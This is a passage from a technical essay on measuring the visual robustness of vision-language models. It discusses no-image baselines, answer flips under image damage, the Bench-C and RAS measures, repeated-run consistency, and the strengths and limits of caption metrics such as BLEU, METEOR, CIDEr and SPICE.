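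Gemini 3 Pro's visual gain on MicroVQA is about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored only five points higher with images but 13 points lower without them, so the larger gain does not mean that it sees twice as well. A model can raise its visual gain by guessing less often or less well when the image is missing. Refusing to answer can have the same effect, because a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. Yet Asadi and colleagues argue that a model grounded in what it sees should decline to answer and ask for the missing picture.

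In one study, models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 received 200 questions about images that did not exist. Most did not ask for the missing image. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people.

### How many questions need the image

In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 open models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, on the questions from 33 existing datasets without showing them the images. They used the results to build DatBench, a cleaned collection, and sorted the questions that models could answer without the images into three kinds. Some need only world knowledge, such as how many stages a mosquito's development has. Others have a typical answer, such as the colour of a toilet.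 The rest can be worked out from the question's text, such as how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30.

For most open-ended questions, the team discarded an item if even one of the 27 models got it right without the image. It set higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions and for others with few plausible answers, because with enough models somebody will guess right. If $M$ models guess at random among $N$ options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

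$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}$$

which for 27 models and four options comes to more than 99.9%.

This filter removed 72.07% of the questions in the "General" group, most of which come from VQAv2. Balanced pairs were meant to prevent correct guessing, but they limit it only for a single model, which gives the same answer for both images of a pair if it cannot see them. Among 27 models, one may say "white" and another "blue", so together they can answer correctly for both images. The 72% therefore overstates how many questions any one model can guess. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's score fell from 78.9% on the original General group to 59.8% on the full cleaned version, which also excludes a small number of mislabelled or ambiguous questions.

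The gap between accuracy with and without images varied widely by skill, from 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for locating objects to 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. A robustness test built on counting questions will therefore detect visual damage that one built on mathematics mostly misses. The spatial figure calls for the same caution as MMMU-Pro, because Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct got only 13.2% of the original spatial questions right even with the images. Successful guessing therefore cannot be the main reason for the small gap.

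Singla and colleagues kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. It based one on the original question, one on simpler sub-questions about the image, and one on both. It wrote the fourth, called Vision-Grounded, from the image alone. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the free-text answers.

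Six open models with up to 11 billion parameters also answered without the image, and their accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. Even on the original questions, they scored 40–69% with the image and only 5–9% without it. The team did not test proprietary models this way because of the cost, so the result can't be compared directly with the much higher figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

All eleven models in the full test scored lowest on the Vision-Grounded questions. The paper links this to the removal of clues from the text, but the no-image results suggest that this was not the main cause. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on the Vision-Grounded ones. Without the image, it fell only from 8.7% to 3.9%, so it had rarely guessed correctly from the original text alone. The new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini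 supplied for them.

Singla and colleagues found blind scores of only 5–9%, while DatBench's filter discarded 72% of a large collection, but the two figures measure different things. DatBench counts a question as guessable if any model in a large pool gets it right without the image, while Singla and colleagues score each model separately. Their questions also offered no answer options, and a model that asked for the missing picture instead of guessing would have scored zero. The share of a benchmark's questions that need no image therefore depends on the model, the answer format and the prompt, so a robustness study has to measure the no-image baseline under the same conditions as its other scores.

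### Is guessing a fault?

One might object that a model should rely on its priors when it sees poorly. People do the same when they recognise a friend in fog by the coat. In terms of probability, the best estimate combines what the image shows with what was likely beforehand:

$$P(a \mid I, Q) \propto P(I \mid a, Q)\; P(a \mid Q)$$

Here $a$ is an answer, $I$ the image and $Q$ the question. Suppose that 80% of the animals on tables are cats and 20% are dogs, and that a dog is twice as likely as a cat to produce the blurred outline in the image. The odds are then 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one in favour of a cat, so "cat" is still the best answer even though the outline looks more like a dog. If the photograph is sharp and a dog is a hundred times as likely as a cat to produce it, the odds become 25 to one in favour of a dog. A model that worked this way would rely on its priors exactly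 as much as the damage to the image warranted, and it would be right more often than one that ignored them.

This is a good defence of the model, but a stable score still doesn't show that the model's vision is robust. If we accept the defence, the score measures how the whole system performs on one particular mix of questions. A company may find that useful before it releases a product, provided that its users ask similar questions about similar scenes, but they may not. People rarely ask what colour a toilet is unless they have some reason to doubt that it is white, and a blind user who wants to know which animal is on the table isn't helped by the fact that it is usually a cat.

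The defence also assumes that the model becomes less certain as the image gets worse and that it gives the image proper weight. The invented crowd of ninety-eight people is evidence against the first assumption. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested the second in *Seeing is Believing*, using 4,500 questions about clear images of unusual but possible scenes. They asked each model the questions without the images, excluded those it answered correctly, and counted how often it kept its wrong answer once it had the image.

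GPT-5.5 reported what the image showed in 26.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B in 42.7%. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and most of the models reported the correct answer, 114, instead. Larger models in the same family usually did better, although the team stresses that size does not solve the problem. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its rate from 42.7% to 47.7%. The images were undamaged, so poor visibility does not explain the models' reliance on priors.

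### What filtering cannot fix

Removing guessable questions makes a test more sensitive to visual damage, but how well this works depends on the models used to find those questions. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve during filtering, yet the three newer models in the table above still got 45–50% right without images. Models also disagree about which answers are likely. Ma and colleagues found that different models' prior answers matched less than 80% of the time. Even in benchmarks designed so that the image contradicts common expectations, models could answer more than 15% of the questions without the image.

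Filtering questions by models' results also removes those the models guessed correctly by luck and keeps those they guessed wrong. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 74–77% of the questions from the three benchmarks. If three models guessed independently among five options, the method would remove 49% of the questions by chance alone.

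On the MicroVQA questions left after filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The filter can cause such a low score because it keeps only questions the model guessed wrong without the image. If the model falls back on the same guess when an image is unclear, it will always be wrong instead of sometimes being right. The team therefore treats B-Clean scores as a comparison among the models used for filtering, not as absolute measures of vision.

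Filtering out questions that can be answered from the text alone also does not stop models from using their priors on the questions that remain. Suppose a model cannot guess from the words "What is on the table?" that the answer is a cat, so the question survives the filter. Heavy blur then reduces the cat to a grey shape with a tail. The model could not get the answer from the shape or the question alone, but it can by combining both with the knowledge that cats sit on tables. The question still counts as one that needs the image, and the model gets full marks even though it can no longer make out the cat's face, its fur or the wood of the table.

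## Changes that an average accuracy conceals

Even when every question needs the image, a small drop in accuracy does not mean that few answers changed. A paired test compares two averages, so an answer that goes from wrong to right on the deformed image cancels one that goes from right to wrong. Both changes are answer flips, and the drop is the difference between them:

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{R\to W} - n_{W\to R}}{N}$$

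Here $n_{R\to W}$ is the number of right answers that become wrong, $n_{W\to R}$ the number of wrong answers that become right, and $N$ the number of questions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on clean photographs. On blurred copies, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, although 22 answers changed between right and wrong.

### Flips in both directions

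Small shifts of an image produce almost this pattern. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench. Shifting the images made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, a net loss of 76 answers from 1,312 flips. Rotation was less balanced, with 390 losses and 262 gains. Across all the deformations, including overlaid text, the model changed its answer at least once for 37.6% of the images. That figure also counts changes from one wrong option to another, which never affect accuracy.

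Larger models from recent years behaved similarly. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each image, including sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. At least one of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of 560 images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%, although a given shift changed only 7–8% of answers.

These changes help show which answers to trust. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 78.7% of the questions in one dataset, but on 88% of those where no visual change altered its answer. Such questions made up 71% of the total, so the model must have been right on only about 56% of the rest. Average accuracy does not show which group a question falls into, which matters to someone asking about a single photograph.

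Evaluators can also count changes without a reference answer. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) calls a deformation flip-inducing if it changes the model's answer for the clean image, and proposes a method for recovering that answer. The method suits a company that wants consistent behaviour, but it tries to recover the clean answer even when that answer is wrong. If a model calls a cat a dog in the clean photograph and a cat in a slightly blurred one, recovering the original answer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

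Bench-C, a benchmark first released in November 2025 and later revised, counts flips over a much wider range of damage. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) applied 19 deformations at five severities to the images of 849 multiple-choice questions, producing 80,655 deformed versions. They tested 13 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 6 to 16 billion parameters. Across the pairs of clean and deformed images, 12.04% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points, while 16.9% of answers flipped.

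A model's answer can change from wrong to right without the model getting more information from the image. If damage makes the model drop a wrong option and pick at random from the other three, it will be right a third of the time.

The two kinds of flip also have different numbers of answers to act on. Let $a$ be the accuracy on clean images, $r$ the share of right answers that the model loses and $g$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

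$$\Delta = a\,r - (1-a)\,g$$

The 13 models averaged 52% on the clean images, so they lost about 23% of their right answers and corrected about 10% of their wrong ones. At those rates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 66.7% on the clean images, would drop by 12 points, and Emu3-Chat, which scored 35.2%, would drop by less than two. Their measured drops were 11.5 and 4.1 points. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, so it would tend to drop further even if all the models were equally unstable. This would account for much of the pattern from which Sui and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be more fragile.

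### How Bench-C chose its questions

The 16.9% does not describe ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues deliberately looked for unstable ones. They began with about 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks, balanced across types of task. Three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, answered each question at all five severities of every deformation. For each model and deformation, the team measured how much the five answers varied:

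$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ the share of the five answers that chose option $k$. If the model picks A every time, the result is 0. If it picks A three times and B and C once each from four options, the result is 0.56 / 0.75, or about 0.75. Averaging over the 19 deformations and three models gives the question's inconsistency.

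The team discarded questions with an inconsistency of zero. It scored the rest on inconsistency and on how much their images and wording differed from those of questions already chosen, then kept the questions that scored above average. It also gave more weight to questions with higher inconsistency when it averaged the results of the 13 tested models.

This selection makes Bench-C a sensitive test. Questions that every model answers the same way at every severity would shrink the measured differences between models, and many of them may not need the image at all. But because of the selection, Bench-C cannot show how often flips occur in normal use. If the roughly 3,150 rejected questions never flipped, the flip rate over the whole pool would be about 3.6%. They probably flip sometimes, so the true rate is likely higher.

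The ratio of five losses to two gains may not hold for other sets of questions either. A set with more easy questions would have more right answers to begin with, which leaves fewer chances for a gain. The selection also reflects where the answers of three models with one or two billion parameters were unstable, and a much larger model's answers may be unstable on different questions.

### When the answer stays and the probabilities move

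Counting flips misses changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. In a multiple-choice test, an open model assigns a probability to each option and answers with the most probable one. Suppose it gives "cat" 0.90 on the clean photograph and 0.40 on a blurred one, with the other three options sharing the rest equally. The answer is still "cat", so accuracy is unchanged, but the lead of "cat" over each other option has fallen from about 0.87 to 0.20.

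A simple way to track this is the margin that Wani and colleagues use, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the runner-up. In the example, the chosen option goes from 27 times as probable as the runner-up to only twice as probable. A shrinking margin shows that the answer is closer to changing, whether or not it is correct.

Sui and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which combines two changes in the option distribution. The first is the entropy shift. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities $p_k$ are spread over the $K$ options:

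$$S = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. The entropy shift $\Delta S$ is the entropy for the deformed image minus the entropy for the clean one, so a positive shift means the model has become less certain.

The second change concerns how well confidence matches correctness. For each answer, the team takes the distance

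$$C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \max_k p_k\,\right|$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with probability 0.90 has an error of 0.10, and a wrong answer given with the same probability has an error of 0.90. The alignment shift $\Delta C$ is again the deformed value minus the clean one. The score is

$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+\,[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+\,[-\Delta C]_+$$

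where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first product is a penalty for overconfidence, which applies when the model becomes more certain while its alignment gets worse. The second is a penalty for hesitation, which applies when alignment improves but the model becomes less certain. Scores range from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

In the cat example, the alignment error rises from 0.10 to 0.60, so $\Delta C$ is 0.50. Entropy rises too, so neither penalty applies and the score is −0.50. The table compares this case with three others. In each, the model chooses one of four options, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other three.

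| Clean image | Deformed image | Change in accuracy on the item | Alignment shift | Entropy shift | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, at 0.90 | Right, at 0.40 | None | +0.50 | +0.65 | −0.50 |
| Right, at 0.60 | Wrong, at 0.90 | Loss | +0.50 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| Wrong, at 0.90 | Wrong, at 0.40 | None | −0.50 | +0.65 | +0.18 |
| Right, at 0.40 | Wrong, at 0.40 | Loss | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

In the second row, the alignment shift is the same as in the first, but the model has become more confident in an answer that is now wrong, so the overconfidence penalty subtracts another 0.24.

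The hesitation penalty is harder to defend in the third row, where it removes about two thirds of the model's credit. A model that becomes less sure of a wrong answer as the image gets worse is behaving sensibly. In the last row, the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one and its score goes up, because a hesitant right answer has a larger error than an equally hesitant wrong one. A positive RAS can therefore accompany a real loss of accuracy, so the score should be reported with the flip counts.

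Alignment in this sense also differs from statistical calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the answers it gives with probability 0.40 are right. Its average error on those answers under the formula above would still be 0.48. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore get a lower RAS as the image deteriorates, simply because it has less information.

RAS added little to accuracy as a way of ranking models. Eight of the 13 models held the same place whether ranked by RAS or by accuracy loss, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.96. Sui and colleagues stress that the two rankings differ. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, but came third on RAS, while mPLUG-Owl3 came third on accuracy loss and first on RAS. RAS is more useful for examining individual questions, where it can separate a secure answer from one that nearly changed.

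### When damaged images raise accuracy

A model scores higher on damaged images than on clean ones when more of its answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Xing, Guo and colleagues (June 2025) reported such cases in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* and called them the visual quality paradox. They added noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images of several benchmarks. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 23.3% on the clean version of MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, and between 24.1% and 24.8% on the five degraded versions, an average gain of 1.08 points. LLaVA-v1.6's score rose from 26.5% to 30.7% with fog but fell with both kinds of blur.

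The gains did not extend to every model or task. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, which started at 61.6% on MathVista, fell to 52.9% with snow and did not improve under any of the five deformations. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, every model lost accuracy, and defocus blur cut Qwen's score from 77.89% to 54.18%.

Xing and colleagues suggest that damage to an image can suppress irrelevant detail and focus the model on the parts that matter. They measured how LLaVA-v1.5's attention was spread over the image while it answered, relative to its attention when asked for a general description. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, attention generally became more concentrated as the damage became more severe. They also used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words. At one position in a picture of a germinating plant, the final layer produced "plants"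 for the noisy image and irrelevant words for the clean one.

This evidence is thin, partly because the plant is a single example. Concentrated attention helps only if it falls on the right place, which the spread of attention does not measure. The accuracy results for the same model and dataset also fit the explanation poorly. LLaVA-v1.5's score on ScienceQA's image questions rose slightly under noise and blur but fell by more than a point under snow and fog, for an average loss of 0.3 points.

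Sui and colleagues interpret the gains differently, as the result of unstable answers that happen to be correct. At the lowest severity, they found 28 combinations of model and deformation in which accuracy rose. In 11 of these, both uncertainty and alignment error increased on average, and in 9 others the model became more certain while its alignment got worse. The average RAS was negative in all 28.

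The negative averages show that the option distributions shifted, which supports instability, but they do not prove that the models became worse. The penalties in the formula can only lower the score, so random shifts that cancel out in both entropy and alignment still produce a negative average.

A simpler test is to compare each gain with its sampling error, which in a paired comparison depends on the number of flips. If a deformation has no real effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the standard error of the difference between answers gained and lost is the square root of the number of flips. The largest of the 28 gains was 1.3 points, for Falcon2-VLM on slightly brightened images, where it gained 40 answers and lost 29. The difference of 11 is 1.3 times the standard error of 8.3. None of the other 27 gains comes closer to the usual threshold of two standard errors,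 so all 28 could be chance.

Xing and colleagues report neither flip counts nor error bars, so the same calculation needs assumptions. On the 1,000-question subset of MathVista that researchers usually run, LLaVA-v1.5's gains would equal eight to 15 answers. If just 57 answers flipped under each deformation, all five gains would lie within two standard errors.

LLaVA-v1.6's gain of 42 answers in fog is harder to attribute to chance. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if more than 440 of the 1,000 answers had flipped. With 200 flips, the gain would be about three standard errors, and chance produces a difference that large, in either direction, about once in 370 comparisons. The fog result is the most striking of the 105 comparisons in the main table, which makes it weaker evidence than the same result from a single comparison, but the effect may well be real.

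Even if the effect is real, it need not mean better vision. LLaVA-v1.6 got nearly three quarters of the clean questions wrong, so it had far more answers to gain than to lose. A model that starts at 26.5% accuracy improves whenever the share of its wrong answers that it corrects is more than about 36% of the share of its right answers that it loses. For the Bench-C models, which started from a much higher average, this ratio was 43%. Multiple-choice questions make such corrections easy, because a model that changes a wrong answer at random will sometimes pick the right one.

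Some of the fog results also look unreliable. In the appendix, Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision have identical scores on foggy and clean images in every category of MathVista and MMMU. That suggests a copying error or a run in which the software did not apply the fog. On ScienceQA's image questions, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B scored at least 75.41 before the damaged images were restored but 0.00 after every restoration attempt, which suggests another technical fault.

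Text written over an image can raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to image quality. Some of the overlays Wani and colleagues tested were instructions to choose a particular option other than the model's original answer. When the original answer was wrong, the specified option could be the correct one, which partly explains why answers changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong (881 times versus 685).

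### Right once or right every time

Flips also occur without any deformation, because many models choose their words partly at random. The same question about the same image can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models are right every time on questions that people find easy. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants that require the same skill, such as counting mugs or reading the colours in a neon sign. More than half of the questions include an image.

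The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question. If $c$ of the six answers are right, ordinary accuracy on the question is $c/6$. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its accuracy is 83%, but only five of the 15 possible draws of four attempts contain no mistake, so the stricter score is 33%. The family score multiplies the stricter scores for the four questions, which gives the probability that all 16 drawn answers are right. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family has an accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

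The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts and averaged 85.8% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single attempts, at 91.2%, but 29.4 points behind on the family score, at 63.0%. Refusals account for some of the larger gap, since counting them as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's family score to 67.4%.

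The stricter score is bound to be lower, so the size of the drop matters more than whether there is one. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every attempt, it would answer 16 in a row correctly only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some runs.

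Perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

As with Bench-C, these figures do not estimate everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. They also do not show that people are more consistent than models. People who tried the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-attempt scores, and were not tested on the variants.

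In a robustness test, some flips between a clean and a deformed image are therefore unrelated to the damage. If a model gets a question right on five runs out of six, its result will flip between two runs on the same clean image 28% of the time, because $2 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.28$. A researcher can measure this background rate by running the clean images twice, and then subtract it. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided most of these background flips by turning random sampling off, and Wani and colleagues by comparing the option probabilities directly.

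### Can option probabilities be trusted?

Measures such as RAS assume that an option's probability is a meaningful measure of the model's certainty, but a model's raw scores are not calibrated probabilities. On the clean Bench-C questions, Gemma 3 and Falcon2-VLM had similar accuracy (42.8% and 44.1%), but their average entropies were 0.08 and 0.51. Gemma 3 thus gave almost all the probability to a single option on nearly every question, although more than half of its answers were wrong.

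The scale of the scores also affects RAS without affecting any answer. If a developer halves all of a model's raw option scores before converting them into probabilities, the order of the options stays the same, and so do accuracy and flips. In the cat example, however, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.63 to 0.32 instead of from 0.90 to 0.40, and RAS improves from −0.50 to −0.31. Differences in RAS between two models may therefore reflect how their scores are scaled. Comparing deformations within one model is safer because the scale is the same.

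Many commercial models do not provide option probabilities. Sui and colleagues suggest estimating them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. This works for any model that answers with some randomness, but it is expensive and imprecise. With 20 runs, the estimate for an option whose true probability is 0.40 has a standard error of 0.11. Bench-C would need those 20 runs for each of its 80,655 deformed images.

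As a cheaper substitute, Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which questions small open models answered differently after harmless changes to the input, and trained a simple classifier to predict from this whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At 92% precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while Gemini's own confidence scores identified 21%. However, the method predicts whether an answer about the original image is correct, not how it will change when the image is damaged. The five open models also differed in which questions they answered consistently, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.11 to 0.35.

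## Caption metrics that compare words with reference captions

Captioning models don't choose from a list of options, and no single wording is correct, so researchers usually score a caption by how much it overlaps with captions that people wrote for the same image. The usual metrics are BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L, CIDEr and SPICE. None of them uses the image, so the reference captions are their only source of information about what it shows.

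The examples below use a single reference, "a gray cat sits on a wooden table", although COCO has at least five per image.

### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any one reference, so repeating a matching word does not help. Because short captions easily reach high precision, BLEU also includes a brevity penalty $b$:

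$$\mathrm{BLEU\text{-}4} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the caption and $r$ the length of the closest reference.

Suppose a model describes a blurred copy of the photograph as "a gray dog sits on a wooden table". Seven of the eight words match the reference, as do five of the seven two-word sequences, three of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences. The product of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5 is 1/8, and its fourth root is 0.59. The caption is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and it scores 0.59 out of 1 even though it names the wrong animal.

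"A grey kitten is sitting on the table" is a good description, but it shares only "a", "on" and "table" with the reference, and no two-word sequence. Three of the four precisions are therefore zero, which makes the score zero. Some software avoids such zeros by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of each precision for sequences of two or more words raises the kitten caption's score to 0.18, but it also raises the dog caption's score to 0.66.

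How much a wrong word lowers the score also depends on its position. Like the dog caption, "A gray cat sits on a wooden chair" has one wrong word, but it scores 0.84. An error at the end of a sentence stops one n-gram of each length from matching, while an error near the middle stops several.

A caption of a different scene can score high if it shares a stock phrase with the reference. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two COCO captions, one for a young girl on a tennis court and one for a giraffe in a field, that both contain "standing on top of a". With the girl's caption as the only reference, the giraffe's caption gets a BLEU-4 score of 0.42.

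Chen and colleagues, who set up the COCO evaluation server, note that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences because long matches are rare. Their server therefore adds up the matches over all captions before calculating the precisions. This gives one score for the whole dataset, which does not show which captions got worse when the images were deformed.

### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE-L, originally a metric for text summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of this series by the length of the caption to get precision, and by the length of the reference to get recall. The score combines the two, with slightly more weight on recall. The dog caption shares seven of eight words in order and scores 0.88, while the kitten caption shares three and scores 0.38.

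METEOR accepts more variation in wording. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a version that matches words that are identical, share a stem, or are synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, as well as phrases listed in a table of paraphrases. In the English settings, an identical word counts as 1, a synonym as 0.8, and a shared stem or a paraphrase as 0.6. Content words such as "cat" weigh three times as much as function words such as "on". METEOR combines precision and recall, giving recall most of the weight, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered instead of forming long runs.

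METEOR matches "grey" with "gray" and "sitting" with "sits", so the kitten caption no longer scores close to zero. If the paraphrase table adds no further matches, the caption's precision is 0.58 and its recall 0.51, which combine to 0.52. The matching words form three runs, so METEOR lowers the score by 54%, to 0.24. The dog caption has a precision and recall of 0.83 and only two runs, and scores 0.44. Even if WordNet listed "kitten" as a synonym of "cat", which it does not, the kitten caption would score only 0.31.

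### CIDEr

BLEU and ROUGE-L treat "a" and "cat" as equally important. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, gave rare n-grams more weight, on the grounds that a phrase common to many images says little about any one of them. The weight of n-gram $k$ in a text $s$ is

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

where $h_k(s)$ is the number of times $k$ occurs in $s$, $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $|I_k|$ is the number of images with $k$ in at least one reference. The weights of all n-grams of length $n$ form a list $\mathbf{g}^n$. CIDEr compares the caption's list with that of each of the $m$ references by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common:

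$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the average over n-grams of one to four words.

Suppose that, in a set of 5,000 images, "a" occurs in the references of every image, "on" in those of 2,500, "sits" and "table" in 500 each, and "gray", "wooden", "cat" and "dog" in 250 each. The weight of "a" is then zero, and naming the wrong animal lowers the score more. On single words, the dog caption's similarity to the reference is 0.76, compared with 0.90 if all words had equal weight. But CIDEr still gives no credit for "kitten" as a match for "cat". The kitten caption shares no sequence of two or more words with the reference, so three of the four terms are zero and it can score at most a quarter of the maximum.

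Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure consensus, meaning how closely a caption resembles what most people write. They ranked 48 human captions of a man fishing from a canoe by scoring each against the other 47. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first. "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" came last because of its unusual wording, one place below the nonsensical "A man is rowing a man in a river".

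The same paper introduced CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to exploit. With the basic metric, a caption could sometimes gain by repeating safe words over a long sentence. CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeated n-grams, stops treating different forms of a word as the same, and multiplies each comparison by a penalty for differences in length:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr\text{-}D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\;\frac{\min\!\big(\mathbf{g}^n(c),\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\big)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

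Here $l$ is the length in words and $\sigma$ is 6. The COCO server uses this variant, so "CIDEr" scores reported on COCO are generally CIDEr-D scores, usually multiplied by 100.

### SPICE

SPICE compares statements instead of word sequences. A parser turns each caption into a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The reference yields five items: cat, table, gray cat, wooden table, and cat sitting on table. SPICE calculates the precision and recall of the caption's items and combines them as

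$$\mathrm{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Items match if their words have the same base form or are WordNet synonyms, and an item with one wrong element gets no partial credit.

The dog caption also yields five items, but only "table" and "wooden table" match, because the items for the animal's colour and position also contain the wrong animal. The score is 0.40. Of the four metrics whose scores can be calculated without word counts from a whole dataset, this one penalises the dog most heavily. But the kitten caption scores even lower, at 0.22, because only "table" matches among its four items. If the caption said "cat" instead of "kitten", all four would match and the score would be 0.89.

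Parsing errors can have a similar effect. The survey *Video Description* (2018) gives the example of a white dog swimming through a river, where a parser might take "swimming" for an object and "dog" for an attribute.

When an image has several reference captions, SPICE merges their scene graphs into one, and a single caption can cover only a small part of it. In the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, which used 40 references per image, human captions scored just 0.074 and the best model scored 0.064.

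SPICE can also score different types of content separately. In the challenge, the best model scored 0.063 on colours, above the human 0.055, but 0.033 on numbers of objects, far below the human 0.095. A robustness study could use this breakdown to see whether a deformation removes mainly colours or counts. Reporting precision and recall separately would also help to distinguish invented objects, which lower precision, from missing ones, which lower recall. However, precision also falls when a caption mentions something real that no reference includes.

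### Five captions of the same photograph

The table gives the scores of five possible captions against the single reference. It leaves out CIDEr, which needs word counts from a whole dataset. The SPICE scores are calculated assuming correct parsing, and the METEOR scores assuming no matches from the paraphrase table.

| Caption | What differs | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
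| A gray cat sits on a table | Leaves out the wood | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| A gray cat sits on a wooden table next to a cup | Invents a cup | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A gray dog sits on a wooden table | Wrong animal | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| An animal on a table | Vague | 0 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| A grey kitten is sitting on the table | Reworded, leaves out the wood | 0 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

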